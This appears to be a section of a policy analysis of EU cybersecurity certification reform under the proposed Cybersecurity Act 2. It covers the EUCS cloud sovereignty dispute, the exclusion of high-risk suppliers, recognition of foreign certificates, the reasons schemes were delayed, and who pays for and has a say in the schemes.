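Laboratory capacity is also a greater problem for products than for organisations. ENISA's list has grown by only six or seven entries a month. Low demand may partly explain this, but training a team to test smart cards by attacking them takes more than a few months. Assessing an organisation's posture resembles the audits that many companies already undergo for ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. The Commission's presentation suggests that a scheme could build on such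 standards, so many auditors could probably retrain. If certification became mandatory before they were ready, though, assessments would be rushed or delayed.

Most published opinion favours voluntary certification. DIGITALEUROPE's *Cybersecurity Act review* (2026) welcomes the presumption of conformity but argues that schemes should remain voluntary. The German industry paper *Cybersecurity Act 2* agrees, and calls the development of schemes "slow, bureaucratic and costly". According to the Council of the European Union's *Progress report* (2026), member states also generally welcomed the voluntary approach.

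The Commission's rejection of B.3 was reasonable because no posture scheme exists yet. It would be hard to estimate the costs and benefits of a mandatory certificate before anyone knows what evaluators will check. After a few years, the authorities could compare certified and uncertified organisations of similar size in the same sector, and would have better evidence for deciding whether to make certification mandatory.

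### Is "voluntary" still the right word?

Certification would be voluntary at EU level under B.2, but the same package would let each member state require posture certificates from essential and important entities. A company might therefore need a certificate in one member state but not in another.

For products, how voluntary a certificate is depends on what else the manufacturer could do. The Cyber Resilience Act provides a range of cases:

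| Product | What the manufacturer has to do | Is a European certificate voluntary? |
|---|---|---|
| Computer game | Assess the product itself | Yes |
| Smart door lock | Assess itself under a harmonised standard, or have an independent assessment | Yes, especially once the standard is available |
| Firewall | Have an independent assessment | Yes, but the manufacturer cannot avoid paying an assessor |
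| Smart meter gateway | The same as for a firewall, unless the Commission uses Article 8 | Under this law, only until the Commission requires one |

Buyers can make a certificate mandatory in practice even if no law requires it. NIS2 requires organisations to consider the security of their suppliers, and many do so by sending them long questionnaires. The Commission's presentation names suppliers and small companies as possible users of a basic posture certificate. If a small software company's three largest customers all ask for this certificate, the company may need it to stay in business.

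A certificate that customers demand can still benefit the supplier. If a supplier has 30 customers and each sends a yearly security questionnaire that takes two days to answer, it spends 60 working days a year on questionnaires. A certificate that replaced them all could be worth its price. If customers asked for the certificate and still sent their questionnaires, it would only add to the supplier's costs.

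In its *Cybersecurity Act II Position Paper* (2026), the employers' federation BusinessEurope demands that a certificate be sufficient proof of compliance, with no additional national evidence. It also wants to prevent pressure from regulators and public institutions from making certification mandatory in practice. These demands are difficult to combine because the more paperwork and audits a certificate replaces, the greater the disadvantage for a company without one.

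A certificate can reasonably be called voluntary if a company without one can still prove its compliance by another route, at a reasonable cost and without the authority treating it as suspect. This holds even when most competitors have a certificate. If an authority routinely rejects other evidence, it has made the certificate mandatory without the market assessment that Article 8 requires or a public debate about the cost. An authority that considers a certificate indispensable should ask lawmakers to require it openly.

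## Sovereignty requirements and the recognition of foreign certificates

No cloud provider can yet obtain a European certificate, largely because governments disagree about whether certification should include a check on who owns the provider. The draft scheme, EUCS, would cover companies that rent out storage, computing power and software over the internet. The largest, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are American.

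### Technical and non-technical risk

A technical risk is a flaw that someone can exploit, such as the weak keys on Estonia's identity cards. A non-technical risk comes from the supplier's situation, especially a foreign state's power to compel it to act against its customers. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the proposed Cybersecurity Act 2, also counts hidden backdoors, interrupted supplies and dependence on a single supplier as non-technical risks. One of its examples is a "kill switch" that could shut down an electricity grid.

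The smart meter from earlier sections shows the difference. If a criminal forges the command that cuts a household's supply, the meter has a technical flaw that an evaluator could have found. If a government orders the manufacturer to send the same command with a valid signature, the meter works as designed. An evaluator cannot score that risk, because the attack potential table has no row for government orders.

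Some risks are both technical and political. A backdoor in a product is a technical flaw that a laboratory may discover, but the reason to suspect one supplier more than another is usually political. Software updates pose a harder problem, because a supplier that can update a product can change it after the evaluation. Even a perfect evaluation therefore leaves customers dependent on the supplier's future conduct.

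### What the EUCS drafts required

ENISA began work on EUCS after a request from the Commission in late 2019. Its drafts changed course twice.

| Draft | Ownership and headquarters | Location of data |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | No conditions | The provider discloses it |
| 2022 | At level high, headquarters in the EU and no control by non-EU companies | In the EU at level high |
| May 2023 | Similar conditions, but only for the stricter of two grades within level high | In the EU for that grade |
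| March 2024 | No conditions | The provider discloses it |

The 2022 conditions resembled those of SecNumCloud, the scheme under which the French agency ANSSI approves cloud services for sensitive data. Since March 2022, SecNumCloud has required providers to have their headquarters in the EU. A single non-EU shareholder may hold at most 24% of the provider, and all non-EU shareholders together at most 39%. Two American companies with 20% each would therefore exceed the 39% limit with their combined 40%, although each stays below the individual limit.

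France wanted similar rules at EU level, and Italy and Spain supported it. France insisted partly because European schemes replace national ones, so an EUCS without ownership conditions could have ended SecNumCloud. Opponents, including the Netherlands, Sweden and Ireland, feared higher prices, less choice and a trade dispute with the United States.

Under the 2023 draft, an American provider could have reached the top grade only through a joint venture controlled by a European company. ITPro's *EU lawmakers drop sovereignty requirements for cyber security labeling scheme* reports that critics thought this would severely inhibit non-EU providers. It also reports that lawmakers dropped this requirement in 2024, so providers would only have to disclose information such as where they store data.

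Industry was divided over the ownership conditions, including within Europe. In April 2024, 18 European companies, including Deutsche Telekom, Orange and Airbus, asked governments to keep the conditions. Two months later, 26 industry associations, several of them European, asked for a scheme without them. Both sides had a financial interest. Deutsche Telekom and Orange sell cloud services and would have faced less competition with the conditions in place, while many of the opponents sell or use American services.

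The retreat from sovereignty requirements removed the main reason France and its allies had to support EUCS, and the Commission has still not adopted the scheme.

### The argument for an ownership test

Supporters of an ownership test argue that the scheme has to examine who owns a cloud provider, because ownership largely determines which governments can give the provider orders. Foreign law can compel a provider to hand over data, and supporters say that technical controls cannot fully prevent this and that the highest assurance level should cover such a threat.

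#### Can foreign law compel the provider?

The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers under US jurisdiction to produce data in their possession, custody or control, even if they store it abroad. Storing data in Frankfurt therefore does not protect it from US demands if an American company controls the data centre. In June 2025, a legal director of Microsoft France told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French public data would never go to American authorities without French consent, but added that this had never happened.

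Opponents of the ownership test answer that courts supervise many of these orders and that providers can contest them. European governments also use such powers. Under the EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since August 2026, authorities can demand data from providers that serve European customers, wherever the data is stored.

A European customer can challenge a European order in a familiar court and vote for the people who write the law, but has much less influence over an American order or the law behind it. Supporters of sovereignty requirements can therefore make their case without showing that American law is worse than European law. The difference in influence matters for police files but very little for a bakery's online shop. American authorities clearly have the power to compel disclosure, but how often they would use it against a European public body is uncertain, partly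 because some orders are secret.

#### Can technical controls prevent it?

A hospital can encrypt old X-ray images on its own computers, keep the key and store the encrypted files with an American provider. If the provider is ordered to disclose the files, it can hand over only unreadable data. For this use, encryption resolves the confidentiality concern almost completely, and the provider's ownership hardly matters.

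The hospital's patient record system is a harder case because it has to search, display and change the records, so the provider's computers normally process them in readable form. "Confidential computing" uses processor functions to shield data even from the provider's staff. It makes secret access much harder, but the customer then has to trust the chip maker and whoever supplies the software updates. EUCLEAK, the flaw that went undetected in about 80 evaluations, is a reason not to treat such hardware as infallible.

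Encryption cannot keep a service running. If sanctions forbid an American company to serve a hospital, the hospital can lose access to its records even though it still holds the encryption key. A backup with another provider helps if the hospital can switch to it quickly enough. The extent to which technical controls reduce the problem therefore varies widely between services, and supporters of sovereignty requirements are right that some of it remains.

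#### Should the highest level cover it?

Assurance level "high" is already meant to protect against skilled and well-equipped attackers. Supporters of sovereignty requirements can argue that a foreign state is the best-resourced attacker, and that it makes no difference to patients whether their records end up abroad because of a hacker or a judge's order.

The objection is that evaluators are qualified to test systems, not to predict what foreign courts and governments will do. A laboratory cannot learn whether the US government will issue an order in 2029 by trying to break into a cloud service. A new foreign law could also make hundreds of certificates misleading at once, even if the services had not changed.

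Supporters can reply that evaluators would only need to check facts, such as where a company has its headquarters and who its shareholders are, without predicting anything, and that this is easier than most of what they already do. This reply deals with the practical difficulty, but it concedes that the condition is a political decision about which states to trust. Elected lawmakers should make that decision, not a technical working group at ENISA.

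#### Is ownership the right test?

American authorities can also order a French provider with offices and data centres in the United States to hand over data, even if every shareholder is French. A European-owned provider may also depend on American technology. S3NS, which the French company Thales controls, uses Google's cloud software, and Bleu, a company set up by Orange and Capgemini, uses Microsoft's. European control makes it harder for an American authority to reach their data, but both companies still need software updates from the United States.

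Supporters can fairly say that ownership remains a useful indicator, because a provider without an American parent is exposed to one fewer important channel of pressure. But an ownership test can also weaken security, because a customer that leaves a large American provider for a European one with a weaker security team may trade a rare legal risk for a more frequent technical one.

The argument therefore supports ownership conditions for some customers, such as ministries and intelligence services, but not for every service that deserves the level "high". The 2023 draft came close to this by limiting the conditions to the top grade, but buyers and regulators might soon have asked for that grade even where they did not need it.

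### A separate framework for suppliers

The proposed Cybersecurity Act 2 would leave technical risks to certification and deal with non-technical risks in a "trusted ICT supply chain framework". This framework would apply to organisations in the critical sectors that NIS2 covers. According to the European Commission, the usual procedure would have these steps:

1. The Commission or at least three member states request a risk assessment of a supply chain, for example for connected cars, medical devices or cloud services.
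2. The NIS Cooperation Group, in which member states work with the Commission and ENISA, completes it within six months.
3. The Commission identifies "key ICT assets", the components whose failure or misuse would do the most harm.
4. It decides what organisations must do about them, such as using more than one supplier, limiting data transfers or removing certain equipment.
5. Where it prohibits equipment from high-risk suppliers, it lists these suppliers after examining who owns and controls them.

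Under the original proposal, the Commission could designate a non-EU country as a cybersecurity concern, and companies established there or under its control would count as high-risk suppliers. The Commission would consider whether the country's laws require companies to report software flaws to the state before anyone is known to have exploited them. It would also consider whether independent courts can correct abuses, whether attackers operate from the country and whether its government helps to stop them.

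Control means decisive influence, even through intermediate companies. A company also counts if its executive management is based in the country, so moving its registered office to Luxembourg would not be enough to avoid the rules. A supplier could apply for an exemption if it gave clear evidence that the foreign state could not interfere.

Designation would have meant automatic exclusion from EU funding, standardisation and public procurement, according to Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026), a law firm's analysis. Companies in critical sectors might also have had to remove equipment they had bought lawfully.

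The proposal sets a 36-month limit for mobile networks. According to the Commission's explanatory memorandum, this period runs from the law's entry into force, but Le Monde Informatique, describing Article 110, says it runs from the publication of the list of high-risk suppliers. The difference matters to operators because drawing up the list will take time. Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers* describes a proposal from member states for a more flexible deadline that takes account of the level of risk, the state of the network and the available alternatives.

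The Commission expects the removal of high-risk equipment to cost mobile operators EUR 3.4 to 4.3 billion a year over five years, or EUR 17 to 21.5 billion in total. In an open letter, 17 telecoms executives put the cost at up to EUR 40 billion, according to *China urges EU to avoid discriminatory restrictions* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Operators have an interest in a high estimate because they would have to pay, but even the Commission's figure is large. A Chinese government spokesman cited losses of more than EUR 360 billion for the EU as a whole, which deserves more caution because China is the country most affected.

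### Can certification stay purely technical?

Separating technical from political questions makes sense because laboratories are equipped to test products and political bodies to decide which foreign governments to trust. But the proposal does not separate them completely. It would bar high-risk suppliers from obtaining European certificates and from working as conformity assessment bodies. The Commission argues that certificates serve as a benchmark of trust, which such suppliers could erode.

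Huawei and Hikvision both have products on ENISA's list. If the EU had designated China under the original proposal, neither company could have obtained new certificates, however well its products performed. A missing certificate would then no longer indicate anything about a product's technical security. Buyers outside the critical sectors, who may still lawfully choose a Huawei router, would lose independent information about its flaws.

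The Commission could reply that a certificate on a product with a suspect supplier gives buyers false confidence, since few of them distinguish technical from non-technical risk. A warning on the certificate would address this real danger without suppressing the laboratory's findings, though buyers might easily overlook the warning.

#### What remains of the cloud dispute

The proposal leaves much open for a body such as a French ministry that wants to store police files. If EUCS contained only technical requirements, an American provider could obtain a certificate at level high. The ministry's concern about the CLOUD Act would then fall under the supply-chain framework, which is poorly suited to it. That framework's criteria for risky countries describe states that lack independent courts, shelter attackers and collect unpublished software flaws. The United States has independent courts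 and cooperates with Europe against many attackers, so its designation would be very unlikely.

Other parts of the framework could still affect American providers. The Commission names cloud computing among the supply chains with possible dependencies, and it could require critical organisations to use more than one supplier. A second supplier would help if a provider stopped its service, but it would not protect the confidentiality of the police files. Two American suppliers would also satisfy a simple diversity rule.

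France could also keep its own conditions, because the proposal allows member states to set stricter supply-chain rules that comply with EU law and leaves national security to them. It might make SecNumCloud's ownership requirements a condition for certain public contracts and rely on EUCS for the technical requirements. Providers would then need only one technical evaluation but could face different ownership rules in each country.

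That would probably be better than having no scheme, but governments would then continue the dispute over procurement rules or the planned Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission intends partly to remedy the lack of competitive European cloud services for highly critical uses. Another solution would be an optional EUCS profile for European control, which ministries could ask for and other customers could ignore. It could be set up as one of the proposal's extension profiles, though lawmakers would have to relax the principle that certification covers only technical risks.

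### From risky countries to risky companies

The power to designate countries met resistance from two directions. China objected at the World Trade Organization in June 2026. Global Times' *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026) reports that China called non-technical risks an arbitrary criterion and asked the EU to delete or substantially amend the provisions. The complaint has some force, because nobody can score a country's courts the way a laboratory scores an attack. But outsiders can check several of the criteria, such as whether a country has a law on reporting software flaws, and the arbitrary part is deciding how many criteria are enough to designate a country.

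Member states were worried about their own powers. In May 2026, the Council of the European Union recorded that several had reservations about how the EU would identify high-risk suppliers. Several also asked the Council's lawyers whether the legal basis was appropriate. The proposal rests on the EU's power to regulate the internal market, but decisions about hostile states look more like matters of national security. On 9 June, telecoms ministers still described the framework as the most controversial part of the proposal, according to Agence Europe's *Mechanism for excluding high-risk suppliers from ICT supply chains remains controversial*. By July, many governments wanted more say over suppliers, countries and emergency measures, according to a document reported in Tar (2026), *EU govts want revised cybersecurity supply-chain rules to give them more control*.

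Member states then reportedly abandoned country designation for fear of Chinese trade retaliation. Le Monde Informatique reported this on 30 November and Kitson (2026), in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*, on 3 December. Both relied on Politico, so they do not confirm each other, and the Council's May report is too early to show whether they are right. The Parliament must also agree to the final text. Dutch MEP Bart Groothuis criticised the change, arguing that failing to name adversaries could weaken the EU's influence.

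Under the reported compromise, regulators would examine individual companies and consider risks from foreign countries when assessing particular sectors. They could still ban or remove equipment. This approach is fairer to companies that can show their independence, because regulators would not start with a presumption against them. It is also slower than designating a country, which covers all its suppliers at once, including companies founded later. Each individual decision requires an investigation, during which a supplier may reorganise its ownership.

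Listing companies instead of designating countries may bring a smaller diplomatic advantage than governments hope, since Beijing would be unlikely to overlook a list made up entirely of Chinese companies. It would also affect certification. The proposal excludes high-risk suppliers from certificates but defines them through designated countries, so without those designations lawmakers would need to write a new definition. They could also drop the exclusion.

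Suppliers and their customers need to know in advance what will count against a company. A company that buys equipment to use for ten years can plan for a strict rule more easily than for an unpredictable one. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, accepted justified measures against high-risk suppliers, provided that the rules are clear, predictable and transparent (EESC, 2026).

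### Accepting certificates from outside the EU

A foreign vendor can already obtain a European certificate, as Cisco has done through the Dutch body TrustCB. Whether Europe should accept certificates issued by foreign bodies is a separate question.

The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) has provided partial international recognition of Common Criteria certificates since 1998. Its more than 30 members include the United States, Japan and many EU countries. Some members issue certificates, while the others only accept them. Since 2014, the arrangement has generally covered evaluations against protection profiles that members developed together. Other certificates are recognised only up to EAL2, the second-lowest of the seven evaluation levels.

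A European firewall with an EAL4 evaluation but no shared profile would therefore count only as EAL2 in the United States. The limit is sensible because a low level leaves less room for laboratories to differ, but it makes recognition weakest for the thorough evaluations that cost the most to repeat. The CCRA also does not turn an American certificate into an EUCC certificate. The EUCC regulation requires an agreement between the EU and the other country for that.

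Recognition is simpler for consumer device labels. Singapore introduced a four-level label in 2020 for products such as cameras and smart speakers. The two lower levels rest mainly on the manufacturer's declarations, while the upper two involve laboratory tests. Singapore and Finland agreed in 2021 to recognise each other's labels, with Finland's counting as level 3. Germany followed in 2022, but its label counts only as level 2 because it also relies on the manufacturer's declaration. The countries matched their labels by how much checking each involved, which is more informative than matching names such as "basic" or "high".

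Bilateral recognition agreements work well between a few countries with similar requirements, but the number needed grows quickly. Ten countries would need 45 agreements (10 × 9 ÷ 2) for each to have one with every other. A common arrangement needs only one text, but every member has to trust all the others, including those it would not have chosen.

Under the proposal, the EU could conclude mutual recognition agreements, or the Commission could unilaterally recognise foreign certificates as equivalent through an implementing act, possibly with conditions. Unilateral recognition is likely to be faster because it requires no treaty. It lets European buyers use foreign evaluations, but it does not help European vendors abroad and gives up negotiating leverage. It seems most useful where Europe lacks laboratories to evaluate a product.

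### Where the tests take place

The European Commission also wants evaluations at the "high" assurance level to take place in the European Economic Area, which consists of the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. The rule would also apply to any scheme designed to provide a presumption of conformity with another EU law, whatever the assurance level. It could therefore cover many certificates for a company's cyber posture, as well as tests of chips and smart cards. A laboratory in Britain or Switzerland could not carry out these evaluations unless the scheme made an exception.

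The Commission justifies the rule as a way to protect trade secrets. A foreign government might inspect a product's source code when it crosses the border, and a foreign laboratory might store evaluation data with a cloud provider that does not have to comply with NIS2. These are good reasons for a European vendor that would otherwise send its code abroad, but weak ones for a Japanese vendor with a laboratory in Tokyo, whose code would cross a border only because of the rule. A scheme could also require foreign laboratories by contract to meet European security standards.

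Supervision is a better justification for requiring testing in Europe. A national certification authority has no power to inspect or penalise a laboratory in Tokyo and would depend on the Japanese authorities to do so. A mutual recognition agreement could provide for joint inspections, but until one exists, testing in Europe makes it easier to catch a careless laboratory.

Some evaluation work has to be done outside Europe. If a chip is designed in France and manufactured in Taiwan, for example, evaluators have to visit the Taiwanese factory to check who can enter it and how it protects the designs. The Commission therefore allows schemes to make exceptions for such site inspections and for other activities that evaluators cannot reasonably carry out in Europe.

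The rule is also hard to reconcile with the power to recognise foreign certificates. If the Commission declared a Japanese certificate equivalent to level high, the tests behind it would normally have taken place in Japan. The proposal's preamble does not explain how the two provisions fit together. Lawmakers could waive the location rule for countries with an agreement, or limit recognition to lower levels. Limiting recognition would protect European laboratories' monopoly on level high evaluations, but vendors who sell in both markets would have to pay for their most expensive evaluations twice.

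## Why schemes took so long and what the 2026 proposal would change

The dispute over ownership explains why there is still no cloud scheme. But EUCC was also slow, even though it hardly touched on sovereignty. By the European Commission's count, EUCC took 55 months from initiation to adoption in January 2024. Vendors then had to wait another 13 months before they could use it.

The figure comes from the Commission's evaluation of the Cybersecurity Act, which it published on the same day as its proposal to replace the Act. The Act had required this evaluation by 28 June 2024, so it was almost 19 months late.

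### What the evaluation could find out

Three consultancies, PPMI, Intellera Consulting and PwC, prepared a supporting study in 2024. Its evidence included 13 interviews mainly about the certification framework and 70 survey responses on it. PwC had also supplied case studies used in the 2017 savings forecasts, so one of the reviewers had a stake in how those forecasts turned out.

The evaluation covers 2019 to 2023, when no European scheme was in use, so the European Commission could examine how institutions prepared schemes but not whether certification made products safer or was worth the money for companies. The Commission acknowledges gaps in its data on the uptake and impact of schemes and on the experience of smaller companies and end users. Some groups also hardly took part in the consultations.

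The Commission considered it too early to identify the costs and benefits of compliance. Respondents could report only preparation costs, such as accrediting laboratories, setting up web portals and paying lawyers to align national rules. They named better cooperation and shared knowledge as benefits. The promised saving of up to 80% for smart meters therefore remains untested.

Most respondents (83%) found the framework coherent with other EU laws, but 55% called it only "fairly coherent", while 23% called it "very coherent" and 5% "perfectly coherent". If all 70 respondents answered the question, the last group was three or four people. More than half of respondents also saw overlaps with other EU initiatives, which is compatible with finding the framework coherent. For example, a router manufacturer can think that EUCC and the Cyber Resilience Act pursue the same aim and still object to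 proving the same thing under both.

Most of the member state representatives interviewed thought the framework had improved harmonisation, yet the Commission concluded that it had failed to overcome the fragmentation of certification in Europe. Officials had begun to meet and learn from each other, but vendors still had no European certificate to apply for, and national experts themselves described the framework's strengths as "potential".

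### Separating the causes of delay

The Commission attributes the delays to complex approval procedures, political disputes, technical problems, a shortage of staff and the pandemic. It also found that responsibilities were unclear. ENISA, the Commission and the member states all take part in making a scheme, so each can blame another when a scheme is late.

#### Political dispute

The cloud scheme, EUCS, is the clearest case of delay, since governments argued about ownership for years after the first draft. According to the European Commission, foreign governments and companies also applied pressure, and the national authorities' discussions in the ECCG turned from technical to political questions. The proposal for the Cyber Resilience Act in September 2022 also shifted the EU's priorities during these talks.

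#### Conversion into law

A lack of standards cannot explain EUCC's delay, because the scheme could build on Common Criteria and years of practice under SOG-IS. Even if ENISA did not finish its first candidate scheme until December 2020, 37 of the 55 months, about two thirds, came afterwards.

Stakeholders told the Commission's evaluators that converting SOG-IS into EU law was difficult. That is plausible, because authorities that know each other can settle many questions informally, whereas a regulation has to define who may suspend a certificate, for how long and on what grounds. Other causes, including the pandemic and the discussions about leaving out the basic assurance level, also contributed to those 37 months.

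#### Technical difficulty and missing standards

A 5G network combines radio equipment, software and chips from several suppliers. Even if all governments agreed, it would be hard to decide which parts a scheme should certify separately and how it should deal with weaknesses that appear only when the parts work together.

Missing standards are a separate problem. Evaluators may understand a product well but have no agreed requirements to test it against. This has been a problem for the digital identity wallet scheme, whose public review began without a suitable security standard.

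#### Staffing

Between 2017 and 2023, ENISA had only 74% to 90% of its posts filled, depending on the year. With 74% of its staff, a team would need about 16 months for a draft that takes 12 months at full strength, assuming its work slows in proportion. The staffing figures cover the whole agency, so the effect on certification may have been larger or smaller, but ENISA confirmed that it was sometimes short of certification staff.

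Staffing differed more between national authorities, one of which had seven times as many full-time staff as another for similar work on issuing certificates. The smaller authority may have needed fewer people because it issued fewer certificates. But an authority with very few specialists can hardly send one to every working group, and the European Commission concluded that the imbalance held back the development of schemes.

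### The reform the Commission chose

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment Report* (2026) accompanies the proposal and sets out options for certification. The Commission chose option B.2, which combines new procedures with a wider scope, including certificates for organisations.

The European Parliamentary Research Service, which advises members of the Parliament, found that the Commission had made a strong case for reform but left several gaps in its analysis. According to Digital Watch's *EPRS reveals critical Cybersecurity Act impact assessment gaps*, a news report on this appraisal, the options partly build on one another. Option B.2 therefore probably includes much of B.1, which makes it hard to tell how much of the expected benefit comes from what B.2 adds. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments,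 first gave a negative opinion, then a positive one with reservations.

The proposal's explanatory memorandum lists a broader scope among the ways to deliver schemes faster, alongside agile procedures, better maintenance and more transparency. The link between scope and speed is weak. A wider scope can make certification useful to more companies, but it also adds work for an agency that struggled with its first few schemes. A reform limited to procedures would have tested more clearly whether the framework can work. The Commission can reply that companies and governments will put little effort into schemes that do not help them comply with newer laws such as NIS2.

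The proposal contains a remedy for each of the main causes of delay:

| Cause | Clearest example | Main remedy | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political dispute | EUCS | A separate framework for risks from suppliers | Considerable, although governments may continue the dispute elsewhere |
| Conversion into law | EUCC | Model legal provisions | Faster drafting of clauses that all schemes need |
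| Technical difficulty | 5G | Feasibility studies | Fewer unworkable requests, but no easier technology |
| Missing standards | Identity wallets | Technical specifications drafted by ENISA | Considerable where no standard exists |
| Staffing | ENISA and small national authorities | A larger budget for ENISA, partly from fees | Depends on whether ENISA can recruit |

Model legal provisions are probably the easiest improvement. Every scheme has to regulate how long certificates last, what happens to a product that no longer complies and how authorities handle complaints. If lawyers wrote these clauses once, whoever drafts the next scheme could concentrate on what is specific to its products. Laboratories that work under several schemes would also have fewer differences to learn. The clauses would still need adjusting, since a deadline that suits a smart card may be far too long for a cloud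 service that changes every day.

With a feasibility study, the Commission could find out before drafting begins that a product's specification is unfinished or that too few laboratories could test it. It could then postpone the scheme or limit its scope, but it does not always have that choice. For example, EU law requires member states to offer certified identity wallets, so a study showing that the standards were not ready would have been useful but would not have removed the need for a scheme.

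### Can a deadline shorten a political dispute?

The proposal would set a 12-month target for preparing a candidate scheme. Recent experience suggests this is ambitious but possible. The public consultation on the draft scheme for managed security services ended 11 months after the working group began, but ENISA then still had to revise the text and ask the ECCG for an opinion. The group on identity wallets needed 15 months to reach its public review.

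The 12-month target would have made little difference to the two schemes that gave the framework its reputation for slowness. ENISA took at most 18 months to produce its first candidate for EUCC, so meeting the target would have saved no more than six of the 55 months. The saving could have been larger if the target also covered revisions after the first draft. For EUCS, ENISA roughly met the target by publishing a draft after about a year, but there is still no cloud scheme.

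Supporters of deadlines can answer that a fixed date forces governments to bring a disagreement to ministers instead of leaving it to technical experts, and gives companies a date to plan around. But a deadline changes governments' behaviour only if missing it leaves them worse off. In the cloud dispute, France could keep SecNumCloud as long as no European scheme replaced it, and its opponents faced no European ownership rule in the meantime. Both sides could therefore accept the delay, even though neither got the scheme it wanted.

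A deadline for the next stage would be more useful. Lawmakers could give the Commission a fixed period after receiving a candidate scheme to either put a regulation to the committee of member states or publish its reasons for not doing so. This would show who was holding up the scheme, which is often hard to tell now. It would not guarantee a majority, and the Commission might still hesitate to outvote a large country.

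Moving the question of ownership out of certification would probably help EUCS more than any deadline, because governments would no longer have to settle it before agreeing on how to test encryption or backups. They may still disagree about whether to allow self-assessment or which assurance level a product needs, since these questions belong in even a purely technical scheme.

Too tight a deadline can also make a scheme worse. If a working group takes its usual 9 to 12 months, at most three months remain for a public consultation, revisions and the opinion of the national authorities. If ENISA saved time by shortening the consultation, laboratories might find errors only once they started using the scheme. A target of 12 months for the draft and six for consultation and revision would be more credible.

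### Maintaining schemes

A scheme must be updated long after its adoption to account for new attack methods, correct its documents and sometimes add requirements. The current Act barely covers this work. The proposal would create a formal process for it, with its own group of member state representatives.

This is an improvement because it gives someone clear responsibility. If evaluators disagree about how to count an AI model when they rate an attack, for example, the maintenance group could prepare a common rule before laboratories adopt different practices. But the group would need experts from the same small national authorities that already struggle to staff other groups. The rule would also still be late if every change to a binding document had to go through the full committee procedure. Lawmakers could allow a quicker route for technical corrections and keep the slower one for changes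 that alter what vendors have to do.

Laboratories have reasons to want both stability and change. A maintenance process could let them try new guidelines before these become binding. Rasma Araby of atsec welcomed that opportunity under EUCC. The process should also set transition dates, so that a laboratory that has spent four months testing a chip does not have to start again when a document changes.

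### Who pays

The Commission wants to increase ENISA's budget and staff, and fees would provide part of the agency's income. The Council of the European Union reports that its delegations asked for clarification on the fees in spring 2026. The details matter because a fee that is trivial in a large scheme can be a serious burden in a small one.

Suppose ENISA needed three specialists to maintain EUCC, at EUR 150,000 each per year, and recovered the whole cost from certificate holders. With the 134 entries on its list, each holder would pay about EUR 3,400 a year, or almost EUR 17,000 over a five-year certificate. That is not far below the price of a Common Criteria certificate at the lowest level before the Act. With 1,000 certificates, the yearly fee would fall to EUR 450. Full cost recovery would therefore make a scheme most expensive in its first years, when attracting users matters most.

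With fees, companies that profit from a certificate would pay for its upkeep instead of leaving the whole bill to taxpayers, and ENISA's income would grow with its workload. But an agency that earns money from certificates has some reason to favour more of them. A reasonable compromise would be to finance new schemes from the EU budget and introduce fees once a scheme has enough users, with lower rates for small companies.

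The European Commission reports that ENISA had trouble recruiting and keeping senior experts even though its budget rose strongly between 2019 and 2022, so more money alone will not solve the staffing problem. The proposal would also have each of the 27 member states send two national experts to ENISA. These 54 experts would outnumber the 48 posts ENISA was authorised to have in 2017. Several governments questioned what this would cost them. Losing one specialist could also delay a small authority's own work on certificates.

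### Who gets a say

Companies, governments and consumers all want a faster framework, but most also want more influence over it. DIGITALEUROPE's *EU cybersecurity rules* (2026) calls for a certification framework that is useful in practice and for ENISA to act as a trusted coordination hub. The German industry paper *Cybersecurity Act 2* supports a significantly larger budget for the agency and calls for it to develop schemes in close cooperation with industry. It also recommends that the Commission focus on implementing the Cyber Resilience Act to make products more secure. That would spare manufacturers some duplication, but the Cyber Resilience Act does not replace a certificate for a power company's security management.

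#### ENISA as an author of standards

Orgalim, which represents European technology manufacturers, opposes one of the main remedies for missing standards, which is for ENISA to write specifications itself. It warns that ENISA must not become a parallel standard-setting body. Experts on standards are scarce, and if they also had to comment on ENISA's specifications, they would have less time for the established standards organisations. Orgalim would limit ENISA to helping assess draft standards.

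The warning about experts is justified, especially while standards bodies are busy with the Cyber Resilience Act. But manufacturers are also influential in those bodies and would lose some of that influence if ENISA wrote more of the requirements. ENISA could treat its specifications as a fallback, as the current Act does. It would write one only after a standards body had declined the work or missed an agreed date, and withdraw it once an adequate standard appeared. This would address much of Orgalim's objection without leaving schemes to wait indefinitely.

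#### Governments

In December 2024, the member states asked the Commission for a leaner, faster and more transparent way of developing schemes. The Council of the European Union recorded that by May 2026 they generally welcomed the proposed changes, but wanted to participate more throughout the process and questioned some of the deadlines. More participation conflicts with the wish for speed, since every additional round of comments from 27 governments takes time.

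Governments have good reason to be involved, because their authorities have to supervise the certificates and their hospitals and ministries will rely on them. Early involvement can also prevent later disputes. It would be most useful at the feasibility stage, when governments can object to a scheme's purpose before experts have spent a year on the details. If governments can reopen the same question at every stage, the new procedure will be no faster than the old one.

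#### Consumers and the yearly assembly

The Act already provides for a stakeholder group on certification, but the European Commission says its members felt insufficiently involved. The proposal would introduce a European Cybersecurity Certification Assembly, where stakeholders would meet once a year. Orgalim fears that consulting the Assembly will further strain scarce experts. But a yearly meeting takes little time compared with membership of a working group, so the strain depends mainly on how much written work ENISA expects from participants between meetings.

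The assembly could help consumer organisations, which can rarely afford to send a specialist to every working group. But it meets only once a year, so a 12-month drafting period would include one meeting, which might come before there is a draft to discuss or when little time is left to change it. Public consultations on each draft would still matter more, especially if ENISA published a short explanation for readers who are not evaluators.

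The European Economic and Social Committee, whose members include consumer representatives, asked for robust maintenance of schemes, transparency, clear governance and consumer protection. Faster procedures alone would do little for consumers, who would benefit more from certificates that state clearly which functions the evaluators tested and from a way to report a certified product that does not match its label.

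#### Laboratories

Laboratories have to train evaluators, buy equipment and pay for accreditation before a scheme brings in any money. A laboratory that prepared for EUCS after the 2020 draft would still be waiting for its first EUCS customer. Predictable deadlines may therefore matter more to laboratories than short ones. The European Commission also expects the reform to reduce paperwork for conformity assessment bodies that work under several cybersecurity laws. This would help laboratories if one examination of their staff and procedures could count under both EUCC and the Cyber Resilience Act.

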